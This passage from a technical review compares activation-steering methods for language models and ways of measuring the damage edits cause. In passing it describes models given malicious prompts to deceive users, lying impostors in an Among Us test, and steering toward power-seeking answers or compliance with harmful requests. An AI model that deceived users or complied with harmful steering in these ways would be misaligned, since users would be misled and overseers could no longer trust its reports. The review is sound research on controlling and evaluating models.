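| −3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| −0.2 | 3.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The edits differ most just below the boundary. StTP moves the activation at −0.2 by 5.2 but would leave one at +0.2 unchanged. StMP moves the activation at −0.2 by only 0.4. StTP also gives every edited activation the same value of ρ, so it removes information along v much as a projection does.

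### Restoring honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B

Herbster and colleagues tested the edits mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They gave the model a malicious system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and checked whether an edit could restore good behaviour.

In the honesty tests, Herbster and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. In the compassion tests, people described emotional difficulties, and the malicious prompt called for dismissive replies. The researchers computed each direction from 50 scenarios or requests, then tested on 112 honesty scenarios and 40 compassion requests.

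A logistic regression fitted to the average activations of good and bad responses gave both the direction and the boundary. The direction was almost the same as the difference of means, with cosine similarities of 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion. The comparison method added a fixed vector along this direction, which at a coefficient of 1 is as long as the gap between the two class means.

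A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour and for coherence. For each edit, Herbster and colleagues picked the layer and strength with the best target score among those that kept at least 90 per cent of the well-behaved model's coherence. The unedited model scored 82.2 per cent on MMLU.

| Target | Version | Strength α | Target score | Coherence | MMLU change (points) |
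|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No edit, good prompt | – | 93 | 95 | – |
| | No edit, malicious prompt | – | 24 | 94 | – |
| | Fixed vector | 4 | 75 | 89 | −13 |
| | StTP | 36 | 77 | 87 | −16 |
| | StMP | 4 | 62 | 89 | −3 |
| Compassion | No edit, good prompt | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| | No edit, malicious prompt | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| | Fixed vector | 2 | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| | StTP | 24 | 75 | 91 | −4 |
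| | StMP | 3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |

All three edits recovered more than half of the lost behaviour. StMP kept MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores close to the unedited model's for both targets, while StTP did so only for compassion. The fixed vector lowered both scores for both targets. Increasing its strength further in the compassion tests reduced MMLU accuracy to below 25 per cent, the level of random guessing.

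The compassion results support conditional editing fairly well. StTP had nearly the same target score as the fixed vector, with better coherence and a smaller MMLU loss. Over ten-turn conversations, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4 to 18 per cent with the fixed vector. It rose less with StTP and almost not at all with StMP.

These scores come from editing every token, including those of the malicious prompt. When Herbster and colleagues edited only the generated tokens, honesty reached just 38 to 42. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer.

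### Why the conditional honesty edit cost 16 points

When steering for honesty, StTP lowered MMLU accuracy slightly more than the fixed vector did, with about the same gain in the target score. StTP is meant to leave harmless text alone, which should include MMLU's exam questions, since they aren't dishonest.

Herbster and colleagues trace the loss to the position of the boundary. The classifier learned to separate honest from dishonest accounts of a mistake, and ordinary text is neither. In Llama, tokens from the MMLU and AlpacaEval prompts fall near or below the boundary, so StTP edits them as if they were dishonest. It also moves them a long way, because its target lies 36 standard deviations above the average honest response. (These are standard deviations of whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens.)

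StMP used the same direction, boundary and layer but caused a loss of only 3 points. This fits the explanation, since StMP barely moves activations close to the boundary. But some of the difference may be because StMP was a weaker edit, as it raised honesty to 62 instead of 77.

With the compassion direction, neutral tokens presumably fall mostly on the acceptable side, so StTP rarely edits them. The classes are also easier to separate, because the values of ρ for compassionate and dismissive responses hardly overlap, while those for honest and dishonest responses partly overlap.

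Results from a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, give this view more support. StTP lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only about 0.6 points when steering for honesty, again with α = 36. But it also closed only 56 per cent of the honesty gap between the two prompts, compared with 77 per cent in Llama, so a weaker effect may again explain part of the smaller loss. The fixed vector raised Qwen's honesty score to 80, compared with 66 for StTP, and Herbster and colleagues mention an MMLU loss at the vector's chosen strength only for compassion. The advantage of conditional edits therefore depends on the model and the target.

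A boundary fitted to two kinds of response can put all other text on either side, so users should check where neutral text falls before applying such an edit. Including neutral examples when setting the boundary might prevent neutral text from falling on the wrong side.

The loss also complicates the study's result in *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the other players. Applying StTP to the impostors raised the other side's win rate from 49 to 95 per cent. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty because, they write, the edits cause no measurable loss of capability. StTP's MMLU result contradicts that, so the impostors may have lost partly because they played worse. StMP, which did much less damage, raised the win rate to 80 per cent.

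### Rotating activations to keep their length

Householder pseudo-rotation (HPR), the method of Pham and Nguyen, turns an activation instead of adding to it. For each edited layer they train a linear classifier with weight vector θ, which labels an activation a as truthful if θᵀa is positive. If it is negative, the edit first reflects a across the boundary:

ȧ = (I − 2θθᵀ/(θᵀθ))a.

The reflected activation ȧ has the same length as a. A small neural network then predicts the angle γ₁ by which to turn a towards ȧ. If γ₂ is the angle between a and ȧ, the result is

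â = (sin γ₁ / sin γ₂)ȧ + (sin(γ₂ − γ₁) / sin γ₂)a.

For example, let θ = (1, 0) and a = (−3, 4), which has length 5. The reflection of a is (3, 4), and the angle between them, γ₂, is about 74 degrees. If the network predicts 90 degrees, the edit turns a past its reflection to (4, 3), which also has length 5. Adding a multiple of θ to reach the same direction would give (5.33, 4), which has length 6.67. *Angular Steering* (2025) treats addition and projection as special cases of rotation when the length is fixed. Addition can turn an activation by less than 180 degrees, and projection turns it until it is at right angles to the chosen direction.

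Pham and Nguyen trained HPR on 45 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions, tested it on 50 per cent, and edited the five layers with the most accurate classifiers. In the table, "generated" is the percentage of written answers whose wording was closer to the correct reference answers than to the incorrect ones.

| Model | Edit | Multiple choice (%) | Generated (%) | Perplexity per word, WikiText-2 |
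|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | None | 29.6 | 38.4 | 13.71 |
| | ITI, strength 15 | 33.7 | 41.6 | 14.20 |
| | ITI, strength 50 | – | 35.0 | 133.74 |
| | HPR | 51.8 | 42.3 | 13.72 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 36.4 | 43.3 | 11.95 |
| | ITI, strength 15 | 39.9 | 41.3 | 17.05 |
| | ITI, strength 50 | – | 41.1 | 4,303.46 |
| | HPR | 52.3 | 44.7 | 11.96 |

HPR raised multiple-choice scores by 22 points in Llama 2 and 16 in Llama 3, compared with about 4 for ITI. Mistral-7B-Instruct gained less than a point. The gains in written answers were also small, at 3.9 and 1.5 points, and with about 400 test questions the 1.5-point gain could easily be chance. The written-answer score is a crude measure, though, since it hardly changed in Llama 3 when ITI raised the perplexity above 4,000.

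HPR raised log-perplexity by less than 0.001 nats per word in both models, compared with 0.04 and 0.36 for ITI at strength 15. This may not show that rotation is harmless, because HPR leaves an activation unchanged if the classifier labels it truthful. A change this small suggests that the classifier labeled most of the Wikipedia activations truthful or that the network predicted tiny angles for them. The perplexity of the model's own edited answers would be a better test.

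The gain in truthfulness depends on the learned angle. When Pham and Nguyen only reflected activations, multiple-choice accuracy returned to about its original level in all three models. Training alone isn't enough either. A network that they trained to predict the whole correction and add it to the activation reached 33.7 per cent in Llama 2 and only 29.3 per cent in Llama 3. (That network has to predict thousands of numbers per activation, and HPR's only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rotation.)

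### Letting strength or direction depend on the input

Hsu and colleagues keep a fixed direction d at each layer but calculate the strength from the activation. Their method, contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), replaces h with

h' = h + (cᵀh + c₀)d.

Training on ten example completions per task determines the vector c and the number c₀, while the language model and d stay fixed. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) builds on the same formula and also trains only the part that sets the strength.

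CLAS can be rewritten as h' = (I + dcᵀ)h + c₀d, so it is an affine edit that applies one fixed map to every input. LEACE has the same form for a label with two values. If CLAS works better than a steering vector, the problem is the vector's constant shift, not the use of a fixed map.

The table gives the average accuracy over 11 tasks, such as solving mathematics problems step by step or translating without being asked. All directions except the random ones are differences of means. The gated method, DSAS, uses a classifier to decide when to apply the vector.

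| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 46.8 |
| Gated (DSAS) | 67.7 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 48.1 |
| CLAS | 82.2 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 58.6 |
| Fixed strength, random direction | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| CLAS, random direction | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

CLAS achieved more control than the fixed vector in every model, but gating did not. With directions from another extraction method, CLAS's gains over the fixed vector were largest on avoiding repetition and on mathematics, at about 35 points each. CLAS gained only 1.5 points on positive sentiment and did worse than the fixed vector on ornate vocabulary.

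Some of CLAS's advantage must come from training rather than from a better response to context. In Qwen, CLAS with a random direction did better than fixed-strength steering with the proper direction. CLAS also learns separate coefficients for each layer, while the fixed version uses one coefficient for all layers.

The evidence that CLAS reduces damage is weaker. Hsu and colleagues steered models towards mathematical reasoning, refusal, or compliance with harmful requests, then tested each steered model on all 11 tasks. For refusal and compliance, CLAS interfered with the other tasks about as much as the fixed vector did. CLAS therefore mostly offers more control with similar damage. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a fixed strength causes the damage.

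Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, let the direction vary as well. They map activations into a space φ built from products of their numbers (polynomial kernel principal component analysis), add a fixed vector z there, and map the result back:

h' = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + (h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))).

The last bracketed term adds back whatever the mapping lost. A straight step in the new space becomes a curved path in the original activation space, so the direction and distance of the move depend on the activation.

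They argue that curved paths are needed because the distance along the learned surface was often much greater than the straight-line distance. However, they measure the straight line between an autoencoder's compressed codes, so a flat space could also produce this gap if the decoder stretches distances. Their clearest evidence that straight steering leaves the surface comes from artificial data on spheres, where curved steering deviated about a third as much as straight steering when the curvature was high.

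Results in two small language models were mixed. In Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 points, compared with 16 for a straight vector. But it raised the judged rudeness of written replies by 26 points, compared with 86 for the straight vector. For their main results, Raval and colleagues measured control, not fluency or benchmark accuracy, so those results don't show whether curved paths reduce collateral damage.

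### Which remedies need training

None of the edits in the table retrains the language model itself, but some need gradient training to set their own parameters.

| Edit | What depends on the activation | How researchers compute it |
|---|---|---|
| StTP and StMP | Whether to edit; for both, the distance | Logistic regression on stored activations |
| HPR | Whether to edit, and the angle | Gradient training of a classifier and a small network per layer |
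| CLAS | Strength and sign | Gradient training through the frozen language model |
| Curved steering | Direction and distance | Eigenvectors of a kernel matrix, with an approximate inverse |

Curved steering needs no gradient training, but Raval and colleagues used 8,000 to 10,000 generated conversations per behaviour. They note that mapping activations back and forth may slow generation. StTP and StMP are closed-form except for the regression. The regression's direction nearly matches the difference of means in Llama, so one could probably replace the regression with that difference and a boundary halfway between the class means. The check at each token caused no measurable slowdown on the 70B model.

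In every model where researchers made the comparison, HPR and CLAS did better on average than a fixed vector, but both need gradient training, so the benefit of input dependence is hard to separate from the benefit of training. SteerScope also ranks learned directions above training-free ones. Curved steering needs no gradient training and sometimes made larger gains than a straight vector. In Phi-3.5-mini, it raised the probability of answers that accept correction by 93 points, compared with 2 for the straight vector, but it did worse than the straight vector in several other tests.

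### Comparisons at equal target effect

Most of these experiments let control and damage vary together. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) instead fixes how closely each edited activation points along the target direction, then measures the damage. It tests seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using difference-of-means directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

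Let x be an activation of length r, s the target direction, and u the direction of the part of x at right angles to s. A rotation that gives the result a cosine similarity of γ with s is

y = r(γs + √(1 − γ²)u).

The matched addition is x + αs, with α calculated for each token to reach the same γ as the rotation. Both edits have closed forms, and their results differ only in length. If x starts with no component along s and γ is 0.7, addition makes the activation 40 per cent longer. Rotation keeps the length the same but shrinks the part of the activation orthogonal to s to 71 per cent of its original size.

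At high γ, rotation raised perplexity on Wikipedia text and lowered MMLU scores more than the matched addition did. Multiplying the rotated activation by 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, or 0.6 nats per token, while scores on the target tasks stayed within about 2.5 points. Edits that give nearly equal control can therefore do very different amounts of damage, and keeping the original length isn't always safer. Restoring the length after an ordinary fixed addition made little difference.

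Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong rotation leaves too little room for other information. Another possible explanation involves normalisation, which *Angular Steering* discusses. The next layer rescales its input before using it, so both edits give it the same input. The difference must then arise in the residual stream, where the outputs of later layers make up a smaller share of the total when the activation is longer. If the edit has disturbed those outputs, a longer activation would dilute the errors.

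This study doesn't compare conditional edits with unconditional ones. The closest comparison is in Herbster and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.3-70B. With the edits at layer 26, the fixed vector raised the non-toxicity score from 20 to 85 and StTP raised it to 83. With the edits at layer 29, answers under the fixed vector at the same strength won only 6 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons with the unedited model, while answers under StTP won at least 44 per cent at every strength. Because the layers differ, these results don't establish that StTP does much less damage for almost equal control.

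## Whether perplexity, diversity scores and benchmarks detect the damage

Most of the studies described so far judge damage by perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy. Macocco and colleagues compared several measures that take little compute, including perplexity, with judgements of the text itself. They found that the perplexity of generated text, a common check on fluency, often misses repetition, a common form of damage.

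### Sixty concepts in eight models

The study compared three activation edits (inference-time intervention or ITI, CAA and Linear AcT) with prompting and LoRA fine-tuning. It used eight models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and of SmolLM3 with 3 billion. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been further trained to answer requests.

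For concept injection, the models had to write about each of 60 concepts, such as "carrot" or "golf", in response to prompts that mention none of them, such as "Tell a story". Mistral 7B wrote 400 sentences about each concept. Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned directly on these sentences, and computed the edits by contrasting each concept's sentences with those about the other concepts. For each concept and method, each model then wrote 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. For concept removal, the researchers computed the edits from 356 toxic and 379 non-toxic texts and tested them on prompts designed to draw toxic replies.

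A larger model, OLMo2-32B, scored the continuations from 0 to 2. To check its scores, the researchers scored 1,200 injection texts and 200 removal texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how closely their scores agreed with the model's. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and a two-point disagreement counts twice as much as a one-point disagreement.

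| Score | Weighted kappa | Identical scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept is present | 0.78 | 84 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 85 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.46 | 69 |
| Free of toxicity | 0.86 | 86 |

The judge is therefore fairly reliable on fluency and less so on following instructions. Many disagreements on instructions came from texts that elaborate on the request without carrying it out, such as a definition of "belief" in reply to "Explain a belief". The judge gave 176 such texts full marks where the human raters gave 1.

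In the base models, edits that successfully injected the concept also made the text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. CAA best balanced concept, fluency and relevance. Prompting and fine-tuning did better than the edits on both concept and fluency, as in AxBench.

In the instruction-tuned models, the edits barely raised concept scores above the unedited models' scores. Fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2, but an edit with almost no effect can't do much damage. A fluency score is informative only alongside the edit's effect on the target concept at the same strength.

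This resistance probably isn't a general property of instruction-tuned models. Yang and colleagues' SteerScope models were also instruction-tuned, yet even the plain difference of means raised concept expression by 0.31 points in the 2B model. Yang and colleagues computed their vectors from answers to real instructions and applied them to the residual stream at the best of 14 strengths. Macocco and colleagues computed theirs from isolated sentences, presented as replies to "Tell me something", and applied CAA to the attention outputs. Either difference could matter, as could the choice of models.

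The ranking reversed for removal, where all three edits reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. Prompting's advantage in AxBench and SteerScope may therefore apply only to injection. Macocco and colleagues caution that they tested only simple prompts and tried removing only one property.

### Why repetition lowers perplexity

The study tested which easily computed measures track fluency by averaging each measure for each of 48 combinations of model and method, including the unedited models, and comparing the rankings. Spearman rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation with judged fluency was 0.81 for type-token ratio and 0 for generated-text perplexity.

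Five of their example continuations show how perplexity can be misleading. Concept similarity measures how close a text is in meaning to the word "carrot". The type-token ratios come from counting the words in each text.

| Continuation | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| A plain passage about carrots as food | 5.15 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
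| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A fairy-tale opening about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The worst text, which repeats one phrase in a loop, has the lowest perplexity because the scoring model gives a phrase a higher probability after it has appeared several times. Suppose the model gives each token of a three-token phrase a probability of 1/100 the first time and 0.9 on every repeat. The perplexity is then 100 if the phrase appears once, 2.7 if it appears five times and 1.3 if it appears 33 times, which is about the length of these continuations.

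The repetitive text also scores higher on concept similarity than the sensible passage about carrots, so someone who looked only at perplexity and concept similarity would choose the repetitive text.

High perplexity isn't a reliable sign of damage either. The question about the carrot's sound is good English, but it is short and uses the word in an unusual place. Fine-tuned models often had high perplexity because they wrote in a more ornate style. Loops lower perplexity and good but unusual prose raises it, so an overall correlation of zero is unsurprising.

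That zero comes from only 48 averages, so a weak positive or negative relation is still possible. Pooling also affects the 0.81, because instruction-tuned models may write more fluent and more varied text even without edits. Type-token ratio might rank several edits of one model less well. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect damage subtler than repetition of the target concept.

Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, found the same problem in Qwen3-1.7B. Steering towards formal language at strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, relative to the activation's length, lowered generated-text perplexity to 0.90, 0.84 and 0.72 of its original value. Pletenev attributes this to more generic phrasing. At a strength of 0.6, the ratio was 1.15, a rise that many researchers would accept, but one completion in ten had collapsed into a loop. A separate scoring model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave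 1.13, so the rise was not small merely because the model was scoring its own text. Perplexity was also closer to the unedited model's at 0.6 than at 0.4.

Researchers who study diffusion language models have the same difficulty. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), they now also report unigram entropy, which measures how varied a text's words are.

### Two perplexities with opposite weaknesses

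None of this applies directly to reference-text perplexity. Let H(a, b) = −Σ a(x) ln b(x), where the sum runs over possible texts x. This is the average surprise of a model with probabilities b when it reads text drawn from a. Leaving out the division by text length, the two measures are

reference-text perplexity = exp H(p, q)

generated-text perplexity = exp H(q, r),

where p describes human writing, q the edited model and r the model that does the scoring. The edited model is the reader in the first formula and the writer in the second.

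Suppose people complete "The cat" with "sat" 50 per cent of the time, "slept" 30 per cent and "sang" 20 per cent, and the scoring model has learned exactly these probabilities. Model A writes each word at the same rate as people do, while model B nearly always writes "sat".

| Model | sat | slept | sang | Reference-text perplexity | Generated-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
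| B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.0 |

Model B has lost most of its range. Its reference-text perplexity is more than three times as high as model A's because it assigns little probability to half of what people write, but its generated-text perplexity is lower than A's. Reference-text perplexity is lowest when a model matches human writing, but a model can minimize generated-text perplexity by always producing the text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability.

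This explains how a seemingly contrary result can also be right. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, studied changes to a model's weights that replace single facts. They made 23 versions each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity on reference text ranged from the original level to about 50,000, and tested them on up to six tasks. Higher perplexity went with lower task scores in every case, and the rank correlations were statistically significant.

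The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after 107 successive edits with each of three methods. ROME and MEMIT alter selected MLP weights, and the third method is a restricted form of fine-tuning. PIQA, HellaSwag and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, while Natural Questions requires a written answer.

| Version | Perplexity | Change, nats per token | PIQA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU, four subjects (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
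|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.25 | – | 78.5 | 57.1 | 36.9 | 18.6 |
| ROME | 37.5 | +0.01 | 78.0 | 56.6 | 36.8 | 17.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | +0.99 | 70.7 | 47.5 | 28.3 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 2,170 | +4.06 | 57.6 | 29.9 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Guessing | – | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

This study measures the edited model's perplexity on human text and compares it with task accuracy. Macocco and colleagues measure a separate model's perplexity on the edited model's output and compare it with fluency. These are different measurements, so the first can track accuracy even though the second fails to track fluency. Neither study tested whether an edited model's perplexity on human text tracks the fluency of its own writing, though most papers on activation edits implicitly assume it does.

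The toxicity edits of Uppaal and colleagues raised log-perplexity by at most 0.09 nats per token, far below the rise for MEMIT. A correlation across model versions that include complete collapse is little evidence that an edit that raises log-perplexity by 0.09 is worse than one that raises it by 0.05. Yang, Sun and colleagues recommend perplexity only for detecting drastic change.

Reference-text perplexity can also miss damage that appears when the model generates its own text, because during the test the model always continues from words that a person wrote. Loops, for example, tend to build up because the model reads its own repetitions, which never happens in the test. A conditional edit may also barely change the model's activations on the reference text, as probably happened with HPR.

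### What diversity scores miss

Type-token ratio and similar scores detect loops but not varied nonsense, because a random list of different words has a perfect ratio. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* reports a single ROME edit that raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to 6,275 and lowered its PIQA accuracy to 54.6 per cent, close to guessing. The entropy of word pairs and triples in the model's output, a standard check for repetition, was 612, compared with 643 after a harmless edit. Generated-text perplexity should be high for nonsense and low for loops, so it is more useful alongside a repetition score than alone.

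Scores computed within each text also can't detect that all the texts are alike. Macocco and colleagues measured the average similarity in meaning between continuations and found that it closely tracked successful injection of the concept. Some similarity is unavoidable, since texts about the same concept, such as carrots, resemble one another. But they also found many cases in which the model repeated the concept's name regardless of the prompt.

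A model's answers can become more similar in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B write 16 answers to each prompt. On a story-writing task, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in one fully trained version, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

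These losses come from ordinary training, not from activation edits. An instruction-tuned model already has low diversity, so an edited version has to be compared with the same model before the edit. Comparing it with a base model would make the edit look more harmful than it is.

Lower diversity isn't always damage, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity among correct answers only. Real narrowing accounted for 38 per cent of the diversity loss on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. An edit that makes a model more truthful might also reduce diversity harmlessly by removing wrong answers.

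Varied, fluent text can also be false. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, added difference-of-means vectors to 13 models while they summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. At high strengths, the models first invented facts that fitted the target, especially when steered towards a sentiment. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. The most sensitive automatic measure at moderate strengths was Distinct-2, the share of word pairs in a text that are distinct. It is a good early sign of repetition, but invented facts don't lower it, so detecting them requires checking the summary against its source.

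### What multiple-choice benchmarks miss

SteerScope, like many other evaluations, grades MMLU questions by comparing the scores that the model gives to the candidate answers and taking the highest, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. An edit then cuts all four to a tenth and moves the rest of the probability to "carrot", which now has a 92 per cent chance of being the next word. The test still records A, so accuracy doesn't change, even though the model would almost always fail if it had to write its answer.

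Macocco and colleagues raise the related objection that MMLU tests recognition of facts, whereas most edits are meant to change style, subject or persona. A stable MMLU score also can't rule out losses on benchmarks that nobody ran.

The MEMIT results above give some idea of how much the format matters. Llama-2-7B kept about 70 per cent of its advantage over guessing on PIQA and HellaSwag, but only 6 per cent of its score on Natural Questions. Format isn't the whole explanation, because the model also lost most of its advantage on MMLU. A benchmark can show only a small drop if the unedited model is already weak on it. On MMLU, the unedited model scored only 12 points above guessing, so even a complete loss of ability could not have lowered its accuracy by much more than that.

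Tasks with written answers are therefore a useful addition. SteerScope includes IFEval and simple mathematics problems, which count as correct only if the final answer is right. For both, the model can write up to 1,024 tokens, which gives loops more room to develop.

### When adding and removing a property have the same effect

An edit that damages a model can even appear to have worked. The protein language model ProGen2 generates proteins one amino acid at a time, as other language models generate text word by word. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) tried to stop it from generating proteins that a classifier predicts to be toxic. They computed the difference between the mean activations for toxic and non-toxic proteins, then either added this direction or projected it out.

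Adding the direction should make toxic proteins more common, and removing it should make them rarer. Both edits sharply reduced predicted toxicity when applied to all layers. When applied to one layer at a time, they had the expected effects only at layers 26 and 27, the last two the researchers identify.

Across most layers, both edits worsened two measures of quality. The generated proteins were less like natural ones, and another model's predictions of their folded shapes had lower confidence scores. A sequence too damaged to be a plausible protein is also unlikely to resemble a known toxin. Fernández Burda and colleagues conclude that toxicity scores alone can't distinguish real mitigation from damage to the sequences.

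A perplexity filter didn't prevent this. For each condition, the researchers generated 300 sequences and kept the 200 with the lowest perplexity under the original model, to exclude implausible ones. If the edits made some sequences repetitive, the filter might have favoured those.

The same thing can happen with ordinary text, as it did when Uppaal and colleagues left out centring. Macocco and colleagues' removal results raise a similar doubt. They instructed their toxicity judge to ignore coherence. Its scores correlated at 0.96 with those of a toxicity classifier, but both could rate broken text as harmless. Their reported fluency scores come from the injection task. The edits' advantage at removal may well be real, but these scores don't show how much of it depends on unreadable text.

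Reversing an edit is an easy way to check for this problem. If h + αv reduces a property, h − αv should increase it. For a projection, (I − P)h, the reverse is (I + P)h, which doubles the component instead of removing it. Similar effects in both directions suggest general disruption. Opposite effects show that the direction is related to the property, though the edit may still harm fluency.

The test is less informative when it is very hard to make the model show the property. Braun and colleagues found that a toxicity vector had almost no effect on Llama 8B below a strength of 2, and at 2 the summaries were already deteriorating. At lower strengths, summaries from both the reversed and unreversed edits would have shown almost no toxicity.

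### The minimum set of measurements

Showing that an edit does little damage requires at least six measurements. Each should compare the same model before and after the edit, applied at the strength that produces the claimed target effect.

1. **Target effect in generated text.** The test should include the reversed edit and a random vector of the same length. Random vectors aren't always gentle. In Pletenev's tests on Qwen at a relative strength of 0.4, one raised perplexity more than 5,000-fold, while the vector for formal language lowered it.
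2. **Reference-text perplexity**, as a change in nats per token, on a different kind of text from the examples used to compute the edit. For a conditional edit, researchers should also report how often it acts on that text.
3. **The share of collapsed completions.** Pletenev counts a completion as collapsed if it is empty or if fewer than half of its four-word sequences are unique, and rejects a setting when this applies to more than 5 per cent of completions. An average can hide such a minority.
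4. **Similarity in meaning between completions**, for the same prompt and for different prompts.
5. **Fluency and relevance as separate judge scores**, with people checking a sample. Where the text reports facts, they should check those as well.
6. **Two kinds of benchmark**, one multiple-choice and one with written answers, both on subjects where the unedited model does much better than guessing.

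## How edit strength trades target gain against damage

The simplest way to reduce the damage from an edit is to apply it more weakly. How much this helps depends on how gain and damage each change with strength. For small edits, there is reason to expect gain to grow in proportion to strength and damage to grow with its square, so halving the strength would halve the gain but quarter the damage. If both grew in proportion to strength, halving it would leave the ratio of gain to damage unchanged.

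### Linear gain and quadratic damage

Write α for the strength, T(α) for the score on the target property and L(α) for the log-loss on unrelated text. For small α,

T(α) ≈ T(0) + gα

L(α) ≈ L(0) + cα + kα².

Researchers choose a direction because moving along it raises T, so g is not zero, but c should be close to zero. There is no particular reason to expect a politeness vector to favour wrong chemistry answers over right ones. It raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers others, and these changes cancel to first order, so the remaining damage is kα².

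Suppose the target answer starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and an edit at strength 1 adds 0.4 to its log-odds. On an unrelated question, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 80 per cent and each of two wrong answers 10 per cent. The edit raises the score of one wrong answer by 0.5 and lowers the other by the same amount. Their combined weight grows from 0.2 to 0.1(e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 0.226, because a rise in score adds more weight than an equal fall removes. The table scales all these shifts by the same factor.

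| Strength | Target answer (%) | Gain (points) | Correct unrelated answer (%) | Loss (points) | Loss per point of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | – | 80.0 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 55.0 | 5.0 | 79.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 59.9 | 9.9 | 78.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 19.0 | 72.2 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 83.2 | 33.2 | 51.5 | 28.5 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 96.1 | 46.1 | 12.8 | 67.2 | 1.5 |

Halving the edit strength from 1 to 0.5 halves the gain and cuts the loss to a quarter. At a strength of 8, the target answer's probability can rise almost no further, and the model has mostly lost the unrelated answer.

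When an edit is meant to improve accuracy, the measured accuracy reflects both the gain and the damage. The net change, gα − kα², is largest at α = g/(2k) and falls back to zero at twice that strength. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports roughly this pattern for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on common-sense questions and on GSM8K, where accuracy rose with strength and began to fall at 0.5, the highest value tested.

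### What the argument assumes

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, turned this argument into two theorems about adding a vector of length r at each edited layer. They make three assumptions:

1. The change in the final activation has a length proportional to r, with a constant λ.
2. This change separates answers that show the target behaviour from those that don't. For each unit of its length, it raises the score of every answer of the desired kind by at least Δ more than that of any other answer.
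3. On unrelated questions, the change shifts the scores of the likeliest answers at random, with variance σ² per unit of length.

They measure the behaviour by B, the probability of answers that show it minus the probability of answers that don't. Under the first two assumptions,

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B(0)).

The function tanh rises in almost a straight line around zero and levels off at 1, so the gain is linear at first and then runs out. (The second assumption as stated gives Δλr/2, not Δλr, because tanh takes half the log-odds. The shape is the same.)

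For an unrelated question that the unedited model answers correctly with probability P₀, the first and third assumptions give

P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · κ(1 − ε)(1 + ½λ²σ²β²r²)).

Here ε is the total probability of the tokens outside the T most likely, and κ and β are constants that depend on the question. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, or 80 per cent for T = 10. Near r = 0 the bound falls quadratically with r, which matches the simple argument.

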